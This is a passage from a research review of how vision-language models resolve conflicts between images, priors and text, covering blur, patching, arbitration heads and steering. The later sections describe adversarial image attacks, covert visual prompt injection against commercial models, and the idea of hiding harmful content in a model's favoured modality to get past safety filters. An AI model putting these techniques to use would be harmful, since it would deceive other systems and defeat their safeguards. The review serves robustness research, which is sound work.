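Here τ is the clarity of the image, which equals 1 for a clean picture and 1/(1 + σ²) for a blur of radius σ. The strength of the prior, π, is the model's log-odds in favour of the expected answer without the picture, relative to the average item. The weights a and b show how much each cue matters, and c is a constant. (The full version also includes a term that separates noise from blur.)

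LLaVA-1.5, for example, followed the image in 73% of conflicts with clean pictures, or odds of about 2.8 to 1. Its weight for clarity is 0.31, so a blur of radius 8 (ln τ = −4.17) lowers the log-odds by 1.29 and the odds to about 0.76 to 1. That implies the model would follow the image in 43% of conflicts, but the measured rate was 36%. Its weight for the prior is 0.22, so a prior stronger by one unit of log-odds lowers the odds of following the image by about a fifth.

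Both weights were positive for all eleven models, although the prior's weight for Gemma-3 was too uncertain to rule out zero. The two cues acted largely independently. In seven models, the strongest blur lowered the image win rate by 20 to 48 points whether the prior was weak, average or strong. To check that the prior itself affects the decision, the researchers added words before the sentence to make the expected answer more or less likely. The three LLaVA-type models' decisions moved in the predicted direction, and by more than the regression implied.

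However, the two cues predict individual decisions poorly. On new items, they explain only 3% to 10% of the deviance, a measure of how far predicted probabilities are from actual outcomes. Explaining 0% would mean predicting no better than the average win rate does. Given one conflict that the image won and one that it lost, the regression ranks the win higher 60% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

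Barua and colleagues' additive rule predicted preferences far better, but it started from the measured evidence strength of each image. That would be circular here, because the image and the question already make up the whole conflict. Estimating the image's strength by subtracting the prior from the result, then adding the prior back, would always give a perfect prediction. Vankadaru and DuTell needed an outside measure of the image's strength and used the amount of blur, which is the same for a large, obvious eagle and a tiny one. Such differences between pictures probably account for most of the outcome in a particular case.

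### Blur that disappears before the model receives it

Many models shrink pictures to a fixed size before processing them. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, so it can remove most of the difference between a sharp picture and a slightly blurred one. Vankadaru and DuTell applied the same blur, with a radius of 8 pixels, either to the original picture or after resizing it to the model's input size:

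| Model | Clean picture | Blurred before resizing | Blurred after resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| BakLLaVA-7B | 74.3% | 67.0% | 34.4% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 78.7% | 76.9% | 36.5% |
| Emu3 | 64.1% | 51.1% | 31.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 74.5% | 65.7% | 48.9% |

InstructBLIP would look almost immune to blur from the first test alone, but blur in the second test cut its image win rate by more than half. Studies that blur the original files can therefore underestimate how much a model depends on a clear image. Studies also need to state the amount of blur in pixels of the model's input so that readers can compare it across models.

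### The object that causes the conflict

In a picture of a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, only the eagle contradicts what the model expects. Such objects typically cover 10% to 11% of the picture. Vankadaru and DuTell outlined them with segmentation software, edited the object and its surroundings separately, and measured the effect on the margin, which is the log-odds in favour of the image's answer.

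Greying the object lowered LLaVA-1.5's margin by 0.47. Greying everything else lowered it by 0.09, and greying a different region of the same size as the object lowered it by 0.03. On ten of the eleven models, editing the object had a larger effect than editing the rest of the picture, whether the edit was greying, blurring or adding noise. The exception was Gemma-3, for which greying the surroundings mattered about as much as greying the object. Shrinking the object to half its size also lowered the margin, by 0.60 to 1.08 in the four models tested.

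Sharpening an already clear object or raising its contrast did not increase the image win rate, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Across nine models, the change ranged from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 0.8, and none of the gains was statistically reliable. Enlarging the object didn't raise the rate on the three LLaVA-type models either. Cropping the picture to the object switched some decisions in the image's favor but switched more against it, and lowered the win rate on eight of nine models. This was one of 19 tests whose criteria the researchers fixed in advance. Seven failed, and only two succeeded on every model.

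Repairing a damaged object, by contrast, made a large difference. The researchers blurred the whole picture, then restored only the object's sharp pixels. This raised LLaVA-1.5's image win rate from 38% to 73%, close to its 78% on the unblurred pictures. Restoring an equal area elsewhere added 5.5 points, and restoring everything except the object added 24. Across the nine models, restoring the object added 10 to 35 points. Restoration software might therefore help with fog, motion blur or a poor camera feed, but it would do little for a model that overrides a clear picture.

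Vankadaru and DuTell note that an attacker could exploit the same sensitivity with a small local edit to the image. Degrading the unexpected object could make the model report what it expected to see instead. As a rough indication of the risk, greying the object reversed between 6% and 11% of the image wins across nine models, compared with at most about 2% for greying a similar region elsewhere.

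But the edits were visible and nobody optimised them to deceive a model, so this was not an adversarial attack. The edits also push the answer towards the model's prior, which an attacker can't choose. That could hide an unusual obstacle on a road, but it would make a model call a tank an ambulance only if the model already expected an ambulance. The researchers suggest that an attacker could use image clarity and prior strength to pick vulnerable inputs, but these cues predict decisions so poorly that they would offer only rough guidance.

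The object's special role may also be limited to pictures like these. NaturalBench pairs each yes-or-no question with two ordinary photographs that have opposite answers. The three LLaVA-type models lost 22 to 37 points of accuracy when the photograph contradicted the answer they gave without it, but greying out the object the question asked about had about the same effect as greying out everything else. In this test, the prior is mostly a tendency to favor "yes" or "no", so no single object contradicts it the way an eagle contradicts the expectation of a parrot.

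### How the image's evidence reaches the answer

To trace the evidence through the network, Vankadaru and DuTell ran each model on a clean picture and a greyscale copy. They then repeated the clean run, replacing some of its internal values with those from the greyscale run. Each replacement covered one band of layers, either at the image tokens or at the position where the model produces its answer. If a replacement lowered the margin as much as the greyscale picture had, the evidence that greying removes must have passed through the values they replaced.

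In LLaVA-1.5, replacing the image tokens in the first eighth of the layers reproduced the whole effect, while replacing the answer position there reproduced none of it. Just past the midpoint, replacing the image tokens reproduced 79% of the effect and replacing the answer position reproduced 32%. In the last eighth, the figures were 7% and 98%. In all eleven models, the answer position's share overtook the image tokens' share between 53% and 74% of the way through the network, earliest in Llama-3.2 and latest in Fuyu. The image thus influences the answer fairly late, even in designs that handle images very differently.

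The researchers next looked for arbitration heads, which they defined as the 20 attention heads whose output most favours the image's answer. They replaced each head's output with its average over many items, which removes whatever the head contributes about the particular picture. This reversed between 4% and 25% of image wins in models from seven of the eight architectures, more than replacing random sets of heads did. In Gemma-3 it reversed only 1.8%, but this rose to 7.4% when the researchers instead selected heads by their estimated effect on the decision.

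Strengthening the heads was less useful. In the WHOOPS conflicts where the answer had followed the prior, tripling the heads' signal made it follow the image 12% to 33% of the time. But on ViLP, the same change made 3% to 12% of the answers that had followed the image stop doing so, so it would not be a safe general correction.

The two studies differ on whether these heads exist specifically for conflicts. Ortu and colleagues blocked attention to the image in the heads they had found, then asked yes-or-no questions about which objects were present. Accuracy stayed at 87% for LLaVA-NeXT and 84% for Gemma3, although removing the picture reduced both to 50%. They concluded that the heads are involved only when the image and the prior conflict. But when Vankadaru and DuTell removed the contribution of the heads they had found on pictures that agreed with the prior, the margin fell there too,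 by 0.42 to 1.58 in eight models, compared with 0.71 to 2.01 on conflicts.

The difference may come from counting answers instead of measuring margins. When the picture agreed with the prior, removing the heads changed only 1% to 6% of decisions, because both supported the same answer and the margin could shrink without changing it. An accuracy test could easily miss that smaller margin. The evidence also reached the answer position at a similar depth with and without a conflict. A shared pathway for reading images therefore explains the results better than a mechanism used only for conflicts, although the two studies used different interventions and tasks.

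### Recent commercial models

In November 2026, Vankadaru and DuTell repeated part of the test on three commercial models. They asked each model to complete the WHOOPS sentences in its own words, with the picture clean, blurred or cropped. The last two columns show how often the model still gave the image's answer when a crop kept the unexpected object or a random region of the same size:

| Model | Clean picture | Blur radius 8 | Object crop | Random crop |
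|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% | 76% | 83% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92% | 84% | 91% | 30% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95% | 91% | 90% | 51% |

All three commercial models followed the picture more often than the open models did, but the gap is probably smaller than it looks. The open models had to favour one of two answers, whereas 10% to 12% of the commercial models' replies to clean pictures matched neither, and the researchers excluded those replies from the rates. Counting them as failures would lower the three rates to roughly 79% to 86%, though some may have described the picture correctly in other words.

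Blur affected all three models, so even strong models depend on image clarity. The size of this effect can't be compared directly with the results for LLaVA-1.5, because the commercial models received pictures of up to 1,024 pixels on the longer side, and a blur of 8 pixels removes relatively less detail from a larger picture. The evidence that the prior matters is weaker. The commercial services did not provide usable log-odds for every model, so the researchers used the average prior of the open models instead, and the effect of that prior was statistically clear only for GPT-6.1 Sol.

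### When the picture only identifies the subject

*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (September 2026) seems to suggest the opposite, since its models relied more on memory when the prompt included a photograph. A false passage might place the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo, followed by a question that either names the building or shows it. For each of seven models, the researchers kept only the items where the model recognised the photograph and knew the true fact with both versions of the question, which left more than 1,000 of 37,970 items.

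These are the percentages of answers that came from memory instead of the passage, for three kinds of fact:

| Model | Occupation, named / pictured | Building's country, named / pictured | Artist, named / pictured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 10% / 25% | 2% / 83% | 6% / 37% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 12% / 13% | 4% / 3% | 13% / 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26% / 61% | 22% / 35% | 4% / 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14% / 22% | 35% / 56% | 15% / 24% |
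| Ministral-3-8B | 49% / 77% | 89% / 99% | 26% / 75% |

The researchers describe this as a preference for the passage when the prompt names the subject and for memory when the prompt shows the subject in an image. The data better support a shift in that direction than a complete reversal. Qwen2.5-VL-72B still followed the passage on most questions about pictured celebrities and artworks, while Ministral usually answered from memory even when the prompt named the building. The gap was small or absent for birth years, and Gemma-3-27B showed little or no shift towards memory on any kind of fact.

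The proposed explanation is timing. Each layer contains a small network, called an MLP, that processes each token separately. In the early and middle layers, these MLPs add stored facts about a subject to its tokens. When the prompt names the Eiffel Tower, attention links the name to the passage early enough to suppress this step. The model takes longer to recognise the tower in a photograph, so the stored facts are added before it can connect the tower to the passage.

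Several interventions support this account in the three smaller models. Disabling the MLPs at the subject's tokens moved answers about photographs towards the passage but had less effect on answers about names. When the researchers stopped a name's tokens from attending to the passage, the models shifted strongly towards memory, and restoring the MLPs' original outputs cancelled most of that shift. The researchers also copied a photograph's representation from a late layer into the first one, so the model had a processed version of the picture from the start. Memory answers fell to near the rate for named subjects.

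Asking the models to identify the subject and reason before answering still left a gap of 16 to 31 points. Changing the passage worked better. When the passage showed the same photograph and referred to "the entity pictured", all three models answered questions about photographs from memory less often. A different photograph of the same subject helped less. The models apparently apply the passage's claim only when they can easily match the passage's subject to the question's.

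These results are compatible with models often following the image over the text. The wolf picture shows the sun, so it supports an answer that contradicts what the model expects, whereas a photograph of the Eiffel Tower only identifies the building. If a model answers a question about the tower from memory, its answer therefore contradicts the passage but not the photograph.

Late processing may also matter less for the wolf. Evidence about the sun only has to reach the answer position before the model responds, and according to the crossing measurements, it arrives in the second half of the network. In the building test, the model has to recognize the building before the early and middle layers add the stored facts. No study has measured both kinds of conflict on the same pictures, so this link between the two findings is an inference.

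## Evidence from inside the network

If a passage says the sky is grey and the photograph shows it is blue, a model that answers "grey" may have failed to detect the blue, or it may have detected it and followed the passage anyway. A better vision encoder would help with the first problem but not the second. In the blur series by Pan and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B often stopped giving an answer it could still get from the photograph once a passage contradicted that answer, which points to the second problem. Other researchers have looked for more direct evidence in the network's internal states.

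### Reading and replacing internal states

After each layer, the network holds a vector for every token, called the token's hidden state. Researchers can read these vectors by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from them, such as the colour of a banana. A successful probe shows that the fact is present in the vectors, though the model may not use it. Another method, the logit lens, takes the hidden state at the answer position partway through the network and applies the model's final step, which converts a hidden state into a score for every possible next token. The scores indicate which answer is ahead at that depth.

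Both methods are observational, so neither can show that a hidden state affects the answer. Activation patching, which Vankadaru and DuTell used to trace the image's pathway, can show this. Researchers copy hidden states from a run with, for example, a picture of a yellow banana into a run with a picture of a blue one. If the answer changes from "blue" to "yellow", the copied states carry information that affects the answer.

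### Does the model register the picture?

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, gave four models mismatched images and captions, such as a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat". The prompt told the model whether to report the picture or the caption, so the test measures how well a model can follow one source and ignore the other when asked. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when asked to report the caption than when asked to report the picture, because they kept naming what was in the picture.

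Qwen2.5-VL did not consistently favor either modality. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, it reported the picture correctly in 91.7% of cases and the caption in 86.0%. On CIFAR-10, it reported the caption correctly in 98.3% of cases but the picture in only 34.5%. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide, so weak visual evidence may explain part of the drop.

Probes on the Pascal VOC pairs recovered both the picture's object and the caption's object with high accuracy after the early layers, whichever one the prompt asked for. By the last layers, another probe distinguished matching from mismatched pairs almost perfectly. The models therefore had the information they needed, at least on this set. But Qwen2.5-VL did well on Pascal VOC, so these results don't show why it failed on CIFAR-10.

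Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested ten models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on 493 pictures of objects in the wrong colour. There was no passage, so the picture conflicted only with the model's prior about the object's colour. The researchers compared successes, where the model favoured the pictured colour, with failures, where it favoured the expected one. Probes could read the pictured colour from the hidden states a tenth of the way through every network, about equally well in both cases. The researchers also measured the distance between the hidden states for a recoloured object and those for the ordinary one. The average distance in successes was between 0.81 and 1.20 times that in failures. They conclude that the models encode the colour but the prior then overrides it.

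Their way of identifying failures makes this less certain. They count a case as a success if the picture's colour scores higher than the expected colour at the final layer. By that measure, InternVL2 succeeded on 58% of the pictures, yet in a later experiment it was 83.6% accurate on 293 of the same pictures. The same criterion could produce both figures only if the model had failed on about four fifths of the other 200. The criteria probably differ, and some of the "failures" may be pictures the model would have answered correctly.

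One of the reported correlations is also weaker evidence than it seems. Across seven models, the gap between the two scores at the final layer predicts the success rate well (a rank correlation of 0.85), while the distance between hidden states does not. But the sign of the score gap defines a success, so a strong correlation is almost guaranteed.

In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct images from the hidden states of three vision-language models. They trained an image generator only on ordinary photographs, then gave it the models' final-layer states for pictures of animals with an altered number of legs. The models almost never reported the altered number, but human annotators counted it in 93% to 98% of the reconstructed pictures. Because the generator had never trained on such animals, the altered number must have come from the models' hidden states.

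This is good evidence that the visual detail survives, but it doesn't prove that the models encoded the number and then failed to report it. Redrawing a five-legged horse requires only the shape and position of each leg, while answering the question requires counting them. Colour is a fairer test, since a model that has encoded blue needs little further processing to answer.

Li and colleagues also compared altered pictures with sentences that make the same claims, and told six models either to use the evidence or to ignore it. When told to ignore it, the models were about equally accurate with pictures (68.9%) and sentences (69.5%). When told to use it, they followed the sentences 73.9% of the time but the pictures only 45.7%. The sentences should be easier to use because they state the answer outright, as the passages in most preference tests do.

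### Where the choice takes shape

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used the logit lens to find the layer at which the picture's colour first overtakes the expected one. This crossover came between 36% and 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model. An early crossover did not make a model more reliable. LLaVA-OneVision crossed over at 60% and ended up favouring the picture in 96% of cases, while InternVL2 crossed over at 66% and ended up favouring it in 58%.

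The opposite can happen when an image conflicts with a text passage. According to *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026), even when the model's final answer follows the text, the model favors the image's answer in the early and middle layers and switches to the text's answer only in the late layers.

Models seem to resolve the conflict at different depths in the network. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* introduces CLEVR-CONFLICT, a controlled set of images paired with statements that contradict them. LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image in 9.2% of these conflicts and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%. Under the logit lens, LLaVA's answer settled in the middle of the network, while Qwen's switched sharply in the late layers.

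The researchers then replaced the output of the MLPs in the layers where each model commits. This reversed 73.3% of Qwen's text-following answers but only 23.4% of LLaVA's, which suggests that LLaVA's choice depends on more parts of the network. The two percentages have very different bases, though. Qwen followed the text in at most 19% of conflicts, so the reversals would change at most 14% of all its answers, compared with up to 21% for LLaVA. The MLPs favoured the language-based answer only when a conflicting statement had already activated it, so they amplify the text's influence rather than create it.

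Patching results depend heavily on which tokens the researchers overwrite. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied hidden states near the crossover layer from the run with the ordinary picture into the run with the recoloured one. Replacing the states of all tokens changed the answer from the picture's colour to the expected one in 60% to 84% of cases. Replacing only the image tokens did so in 51% to 84% of cases, only the text tokens in at most 2%, and only the last token in 0% to 1%.

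They take this as a sign that last-token patching, a standard method for text-only models, fails for vision-language models. Timing explains the result better. In LLaVA-v1.5 the crossover comes at about layer 13 of 32, but Vankadaru and DuTell found that the image's contribution to LLaVA models moves to the answer position around layers 20 to 23, where they also found their arbitration heads. Patching the last token before those layers replaces a state that has not yet received most of the evidence.

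Copying in the image tokens of a yellow banana also amounts to swapping the picture partway through the run. The experiment shows that those tokens still hold the colour information that determines the answer at that depth, but not that the model weighs the picture against its prior there.

Detecting a conflict also seems to be separate from resolving it. *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds that a probe can detect disagreement between the sources from the intermediate layers of LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The attention patterns associated with detection and resolution diverge at different stages of the network. A model can therefore encode a conflict without mentioning it, which may be why Pezeshkpour and colleagues found models so poor at reporting mismatches.

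### Steering along a preference direction

If a model has the image's evidence but follows the text, it may be possible to change its choice without retraining. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, tried this on MC², a benchmark they built and Pan and colleagues later used for their blur series. They chose conflicts in which even weak models could read each source, and every model they tested scored above 95% with either source alone. Each question has two options, and an answer counts only if the model repeats it when the options are swapped. Most of the 20 models still preferred the text. LLaVA-1.5-7B chose the image's answer in only 13.4% of the conflicts where its answer counted, while Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 leaned towards the image.

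To find a direction that represents this preference, Zhang and colleagues ran each question twice, once with an instruction to answer from the text and once with an instruction to answer from the image. At a chosen layer, they took the last token's hidden state from both runs and averaged the difference over N questions:

u = (1/N) × Σ (x_text − x_image)

They then stretched u to the average length of the hidden states themselves:

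s = w × u, where w = (average length of x_text) / (length of u)

Adding s to the hidden states at that layer while the model generates its answer pushes the model towards the text, and subtracting s pushes it towards the image. The push is strong because s has the same norm as a typical hidden state.

Steering towards the image raised the share of image-following answers from 15.3% to 48.1% in Qwen2-VL-7B and from 37.5% to 57.1% in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Steering towards the text raised the share of text-following answers from 35.4% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 20.9% to 42.8% in InternVL3-8B. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised text-following nearly as much in Qwen2.5-VL (to 61.1%) but barely raised image-following in Qwen2-VL (to 17.2%).

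Li and colleagues learned a similar vector for conflicts between an image and the prior. They scored a model as correct on an item only if it could give both the image's answer and the prior's answer on demand. Models did this on 14.7% of items on average with written instructions, and on 37.7% with the vector and no instructions. A random vector scored 5.9%, so the gain depends on the vector's direction. Fine-tuning scored higher than the learned vector, at 52.7%.

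The gains were much smaller when Nooralahzadeh and colleagues steered three models towards the picture's colour. Accuracy rose by at most 3.8 points, from starting levels between 84% and 88%. In InternVL2, steering helped at layer 3 but had almost no effect near the crossover, so the layer where a choice becomes visible may be a poor place to change it. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) reports that strengthening the preference a model already has is far easier than imposing the opposite one.

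### Attention heads that tip the balance

Hua and colleagues looked for a more precise control by multiplying the output of one attention head at a time. In Qwen2.5-VL they found "router" heads, which favour whichever source the prompt asks for, and "promotion" heads, which always favour the same source. The table gives the model's accuracy when they multiplied the output of one head of each type by ten:

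| Amplified head | Pascal VOC, report picture | Pascal VOC, report caption | CIFAR-10, report picture | CIFAR-10, report caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 86.0% | 34.5% | 98.3% |
| Router | 95.2% | 92.3% | 44.5% | 98.1% |
| Image promotion | 96.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% | 90.5% |
| Caption promotion | 73.5% | 96.3% | 24.8% | 99.3% |

The researchers chose these heads using Pascal VOC, and the heads' effects mostly carried over to the other image sets. But no single head fixed the failure on CIFAR-10, where the model still misreported more than half of the pictures.

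Pan and colleagues adjusted 30 heads at once. To find these heads, they ran a model on a conflict, on its image alone and on its passage alone. They copied one head's output from the image-only run into the conflict run and measured how far the log-odds moved towards the image's answer. They did the same with the text-only run, measuring the shift towards the text's answer. A head's influence is the smaller of the two shifts, with negative values set to zero, so a head ranks highly only if it can move the choice in either direction. Averaging over ten conflicts was enough to identify the top 30 of more than 1,000 heads. They call these arbitration heads, but Vankadaru and DuTell selected their arbitration heads by a different method and for conflicts with the prior.

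The intervention changes the attention scores, the numbers a head computes for each token before converting them into weights that sum to 1. In each selected head, it adds an offset to the score of every token from the trusted modality and subtracts the same offset from every token of the other one:

new score = old score + α × c × d

Here α is the overall strength, c is the head's influence relative to the strongest head, and d is +1 for tokens of the trusted modality, −1 for tokens of the other modality and 0 for the question. Suppose a head gives 20% of its attention to the image, 60% to the passage and 20% to the question. If α × c is 1 and the trusted modality is the image, the shares become 56%, 23% and 21%.

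Pan and colleagues set α to 30, which is far more drastic. For the strongest head, this multiplies the ratio of image attention to text attention by e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶. For a head with a tenth of that influence, it still multiplies the ratio by about 400. The passage remains in the prompt and other heads can still use it, but the strongest arbitration heads effectively stop attending to it.

These are the results on MC², compared with simply telling the model which source to use:

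| Model | Image's answer: unsteered / told / steered | Text's answer: unsteered / told / steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.3% / 61.1% / 79.5% | 42.2% / 64.6% / 86.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.7% / 48.8% / 59.8% | 55.3% / 68.7% / 80.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 33.5% / 38.8% / 61.0% | 54.6% / 57.8% / 84.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 30.1% / 41.9% / 51.7% | 56.8% / 68.4% / 86.0% |

Steering towards the text brought all four models within 7 points of their accuracy with the passage alone, but steering towards the image left three of them 25 to 31 points below their accuracy with the photograph alone. The text evidently still influences the answer through parts of the network outside these heads.

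Control experiments on Qwen3-VL-8B confirm that the choice of heads matters. Adjusting 30 random heads left the image's share at 47.5%, and adjusting random heads from the same layers as the selected 30 raised it to 54.8%. Adjusting every head in the model raised it to 77.1%, slightly less than adjusting only the selected 30. Adjusting the heads found on MC² also worked on three other sets of conflicts.

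A model's measured preference depends heavily on the test. Without steering, InternVL3-8B gave the text's answer in 56.8% of cases here, but in only 20.9% when Zhang and colleagues tested it on the same benchmark. Their two-option format and repeated questions probably account for much of the difference.

Keeping both the image and the text is useful because they usually agree, although Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who already knows which to trust could delete the other. With a matching passage, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 94.5% of questions correctly, compared with 85.4% from the photograph alone. Pan and colleagues therefore tested a version that compares the model's image-only and text-only predictions and steers strongly only when they differ. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) takes a similar approach with two groups of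 attention heads, one that drives the model towards a false premise in the text and one that resists it. When activity in the resisting heads indicates a conflict, the method switches off the driving heads.

### Why attention might favour text

These interventions prove that certain heads and directions can change a model's choice. They don't explain why training produced a preference for text in so many models. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MaLoRA*, propose a cause in the way attention scores arise. At each position, a head computes a query vector, which represents what it is looking for, and every token has a key vector to match against it:

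score = (query · key) / √d

The dot product is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The number of dimensions in each vector is d. A language model learns its queries from text before it receives any images. If image keys lie in a different region from text keys, the queries may match the image keys less well, so images get less attention whatever they show.

Zheng and colleagues used maximum mean discrepancy to measure the distance between image keys and text keys in three models. The distance was 0.57 to 0.95, compared with at most 0.09 between two samples of keys from the same modality. Their fine-tuning method reduces the distance between image and text keys, and it matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on 14 benchmarks with all three models.

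But image keys could form a separate cluster and still score highly with the queries, so the explanation also needs evidence about the queries. The benchmarks measure accuracy, not which source a model follows in a conflict. The separation does not clearly track how often a model follows the text. It is larger in LLaVA-1.5 than in Qwen2.5-VL on the measure above, as the theory predicts, but slightly smaller on a second measure. Qwen2.5-VL has widely separated keys and still followed the image in four fifths of the CLEVR-CONFLICT items. The researchers present the link as a hypothesis supported by a correlation.

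Zhang and colleagues come closer to testing the causal effect of training. They fine-tuned three models against their original preference and found that a larger proportion of conflict examples moved the preference further. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL also shifted more than the 3-billion-parameter version. Training data can change which source a model follows, but the experiment began with models that were already trained, so it can't show what caused their original preference.

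### Steering and deceptive images

Hua, Nooralahzadeh, Zhang, Pan and their respective colleagues all used ordinary or openly altered pictures, so their results don't show how a steered model would respond to an adversarial image. Such an image changes the evidence in the image tokens before any arbitration head processes them. Steering towards the image would presumably give the false evidence more influence. Steering towards the text could help only if the prompt contained a passage with the right answer. An attacker with access to the model's internals could also account for the steering when optimising the image. Zhang and colleagues warn that someone who knows which modality a model favours could hide harmful content in that modality to get past safety filters, but they did not test such an attack.

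## Attack experiments with and without informative text

Many attack experiments give the model only an adversarial image and a question. A few add text that supports the right answer, so the image has to outweigh that text for the attack to succeed.

### Bare questions

Malik and colleagues attacked several versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that differ mainly in their vision encoder. The usual encoder is CLIP, and the alternatives are robust encoders, which developers train on adversarial images so that small pixel changes affect the output less. The attacker had full access to each model. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of questions about pictures. The stronger attack, in the last column, runs in several stages and works against several accepted answers to each question.

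| Vision encoder | Unaltered images | Attack, 8/255 | Stronger attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0% |
| FARE (CLIP fine-tuned on adversarial images) | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L (adversarial training on web-scale data) | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, plus adversarial training of the language model | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

Captioning results followed the same pattern. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, the stronger attack lowered the score for agreement with human captions from 121.3 to 1.6 with CLIP, and from 120.3 to 53.1 with AdvXLCLIP-L. Even AdvXLCLIP-L, the robust encoder, lost about half its performance on both tasks.

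All versions use the same language model, Vicuna-7B, so the encoder probably explains most of the difference. Malik and colleagues also tried adversarially training the ordinary model without replacing CLIP. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and the stronger attack still reduced its accuracy to zero.

Adding random noise to the attacked picture helped the ordinary model far more, raising its performance to about the level of the robust versions. The attacker's carefully tuned changes are more fragile than the picture's real content, so the noise mostly disrupted false evidence, unlike the blur experiments, where damaging an unattacked picture weakened true evidence. With noise, the similarity between CLIP's outputs for the attacked and original pictures rose from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 means the outputs point in the same direction. The defence does not hold against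 an attacker who has full knowledge of it.

Malik and colleagues warned the model that the image might be, or certainly was, adversarial. In other runs, they put random strings or sentences before the question. Under the stronger attack, these prompts improved the ordinary model's captions only slightly. The warnings gave the model a reason to doubt the image but did not provide another source for the answer.

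Attack strength can matter as much as the choice of model. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran an untargeted attack on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, using samples of 500 questions from VQAv2:

| Perturbation budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
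| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

The researchers conclude that Llama 3.2 Vision is relatively more robust, because it lost fewer points at large budgets. But its starting accuracy of 42.8% is far below the 75.2% that Meta reports on the full VQAv2 set, probably because of the prompt format or how the researchers prepared the images. A model with lower starting accuracy has fewer correct answers to lose. As a share of its initially correct answers, Llama lost more than LLaVA at 8/255 (23% against 10%) and less at 255/255 (about 25% against 41%).

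The attack also looks weak. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the picture with any other picture, yet LLaVA still answered about half the questions correctly. Llama did better at 128/255 than at 8/255, although the larger budget allows every change the smaller one does. Sampling error of 3 to 4 points may explain some of this difference.

At 8/255 on VQAv2, the weaker of Malik and colleagues' two attacks reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 75.5% to 26.3%, while Fox and colleagues' attack left the 13-billion-parameter version at 79.0%. Fox and colleagues ran at most 30 optimisation steps, compared with Malik and colleagues' 100, and scored answers more leniently, accepting any answer that contained a correct answer or was part of one. These differences are more likely than the size of the language model to explain most of the gap.

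An attacker doesn't need access to the language model. In Zini and colleagues' targeted attack, the attacker adjusts a picture's pixels until the image encoder's output resembles its output for a chosen target picture. In the untargeted version, the attacker makes the output differ from that of the original picture. The encoder contains only 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in the four models they tested, so the attack takes little compute.

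Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.20 of the brightness range increased the targeted attack's success rate from 9% to 25% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 41% to 46% on Granite-Vision, a small model from IBM. On Phi-3.5-Vision, the rate stayed at about 2%. Zini and colleagues call Phi highly robust, but their untargeted attacks almost always succeeded on it. It was hard only to steer towards a chosen description, at least with this method. They had to adapt the attack to each encoder, so a low success rate may partly reflect poor adaptation.

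*Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that commercial models are vulnerable too. Its attack on the captions of Google's Gemini 2.5 succeeded 79% of the time by one criterion and 81% by another. The altered image includes subtle overlaid text, so the attack may work partly because written words influence the model, as they did in the Stroop-style tests.

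### One correct sentence

An early test of informative text comes from Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*. They asked three models to name the main object in COCO photographs, after attacking the models' vision encoders with a budget of 8/255 or a clearly visible 0.2 (51/255). They then repeated the test with one sentence of context in the prompt. LLaVA had written a general description of each kind of object, and the researchers inserted the one for the correct object. These are the accuracies without and with the sentence, for the attack that produced the most striking result:

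| Model | Unaltered, without / with | 8/255, without / with | 0.2, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87.5% / 93.7% | 52.1% / 72.6% | 8.1% / 37.7% |
| BLIP-2 | 86.5% / 97.7% | 31.4% / 87.3% | 2.4% / 98.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 89.9% / 88.9% | 22.4% / 68.7% | 2.2% / 89.2% |

The sentence raised accuracy after the attack in all three models, and also did so with the two other attack methods. Under the visible attack, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP scored less than a point higher than they had with the same sentence and an unaltered picture. More surprisingly, both did better under the visible attack than under the subtle one, by 11 and 20 points.

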